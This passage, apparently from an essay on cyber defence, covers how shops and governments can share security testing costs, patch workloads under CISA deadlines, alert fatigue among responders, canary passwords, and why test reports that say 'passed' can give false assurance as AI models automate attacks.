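Few small organisations could afford even the 1,300 tests that still leave a 50% chance of a break-in. But thousands of shops run the same software, and its maker could test it once for all of them. A $350,000 test would cost $35 per shop if 10,000 shops shared it. Each shop would still need to check its own settings and passwords, which is a much smaller job. Governments can share the work in a similar way. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a central team that explores how frontier models can help defend the whole public sector.

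To make faster patching manageable, CISA lets agencies postpone more of the work. At one large agency, it found that only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and that 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. But if models make it possible to automate attacks on many more flaws, the urgent share will grow, and so will the workload.

More signals also mean more alerts, and people can only read so many. OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June and let the test continue. In October, so many critical flaws became public that some people called the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cited a newspaper report that incident responders were strained. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, since people were at least responding. That may be right for a month, but responders miss things when they are tired.

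A defender is better off using fewer signals and deciding in advance what each one will trigger. Suppose a company's monitoring software wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 harmless events a week. An employee who spends ten minutes on each of those 100 false alarms would lose about 17 hours. A fake password might cause only one false alarm a year, so the company can automatically cancel any login that uses one and investigate afterwards.

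False assurance is harder to deal with, because a dated certificate or a clean report can make people less careful. The tester's wording makes some difference. After 300 failed attacks, a tester could report either "passed" or "an attacker with 300 tries could still have a 95% chance of succeeding", but only the first invites trust. The result should also have an expiry date. Booz Allen had to add new tests to its report on AI attackers, and it warns in the updated edition that these tests supersede some of the original rankings.
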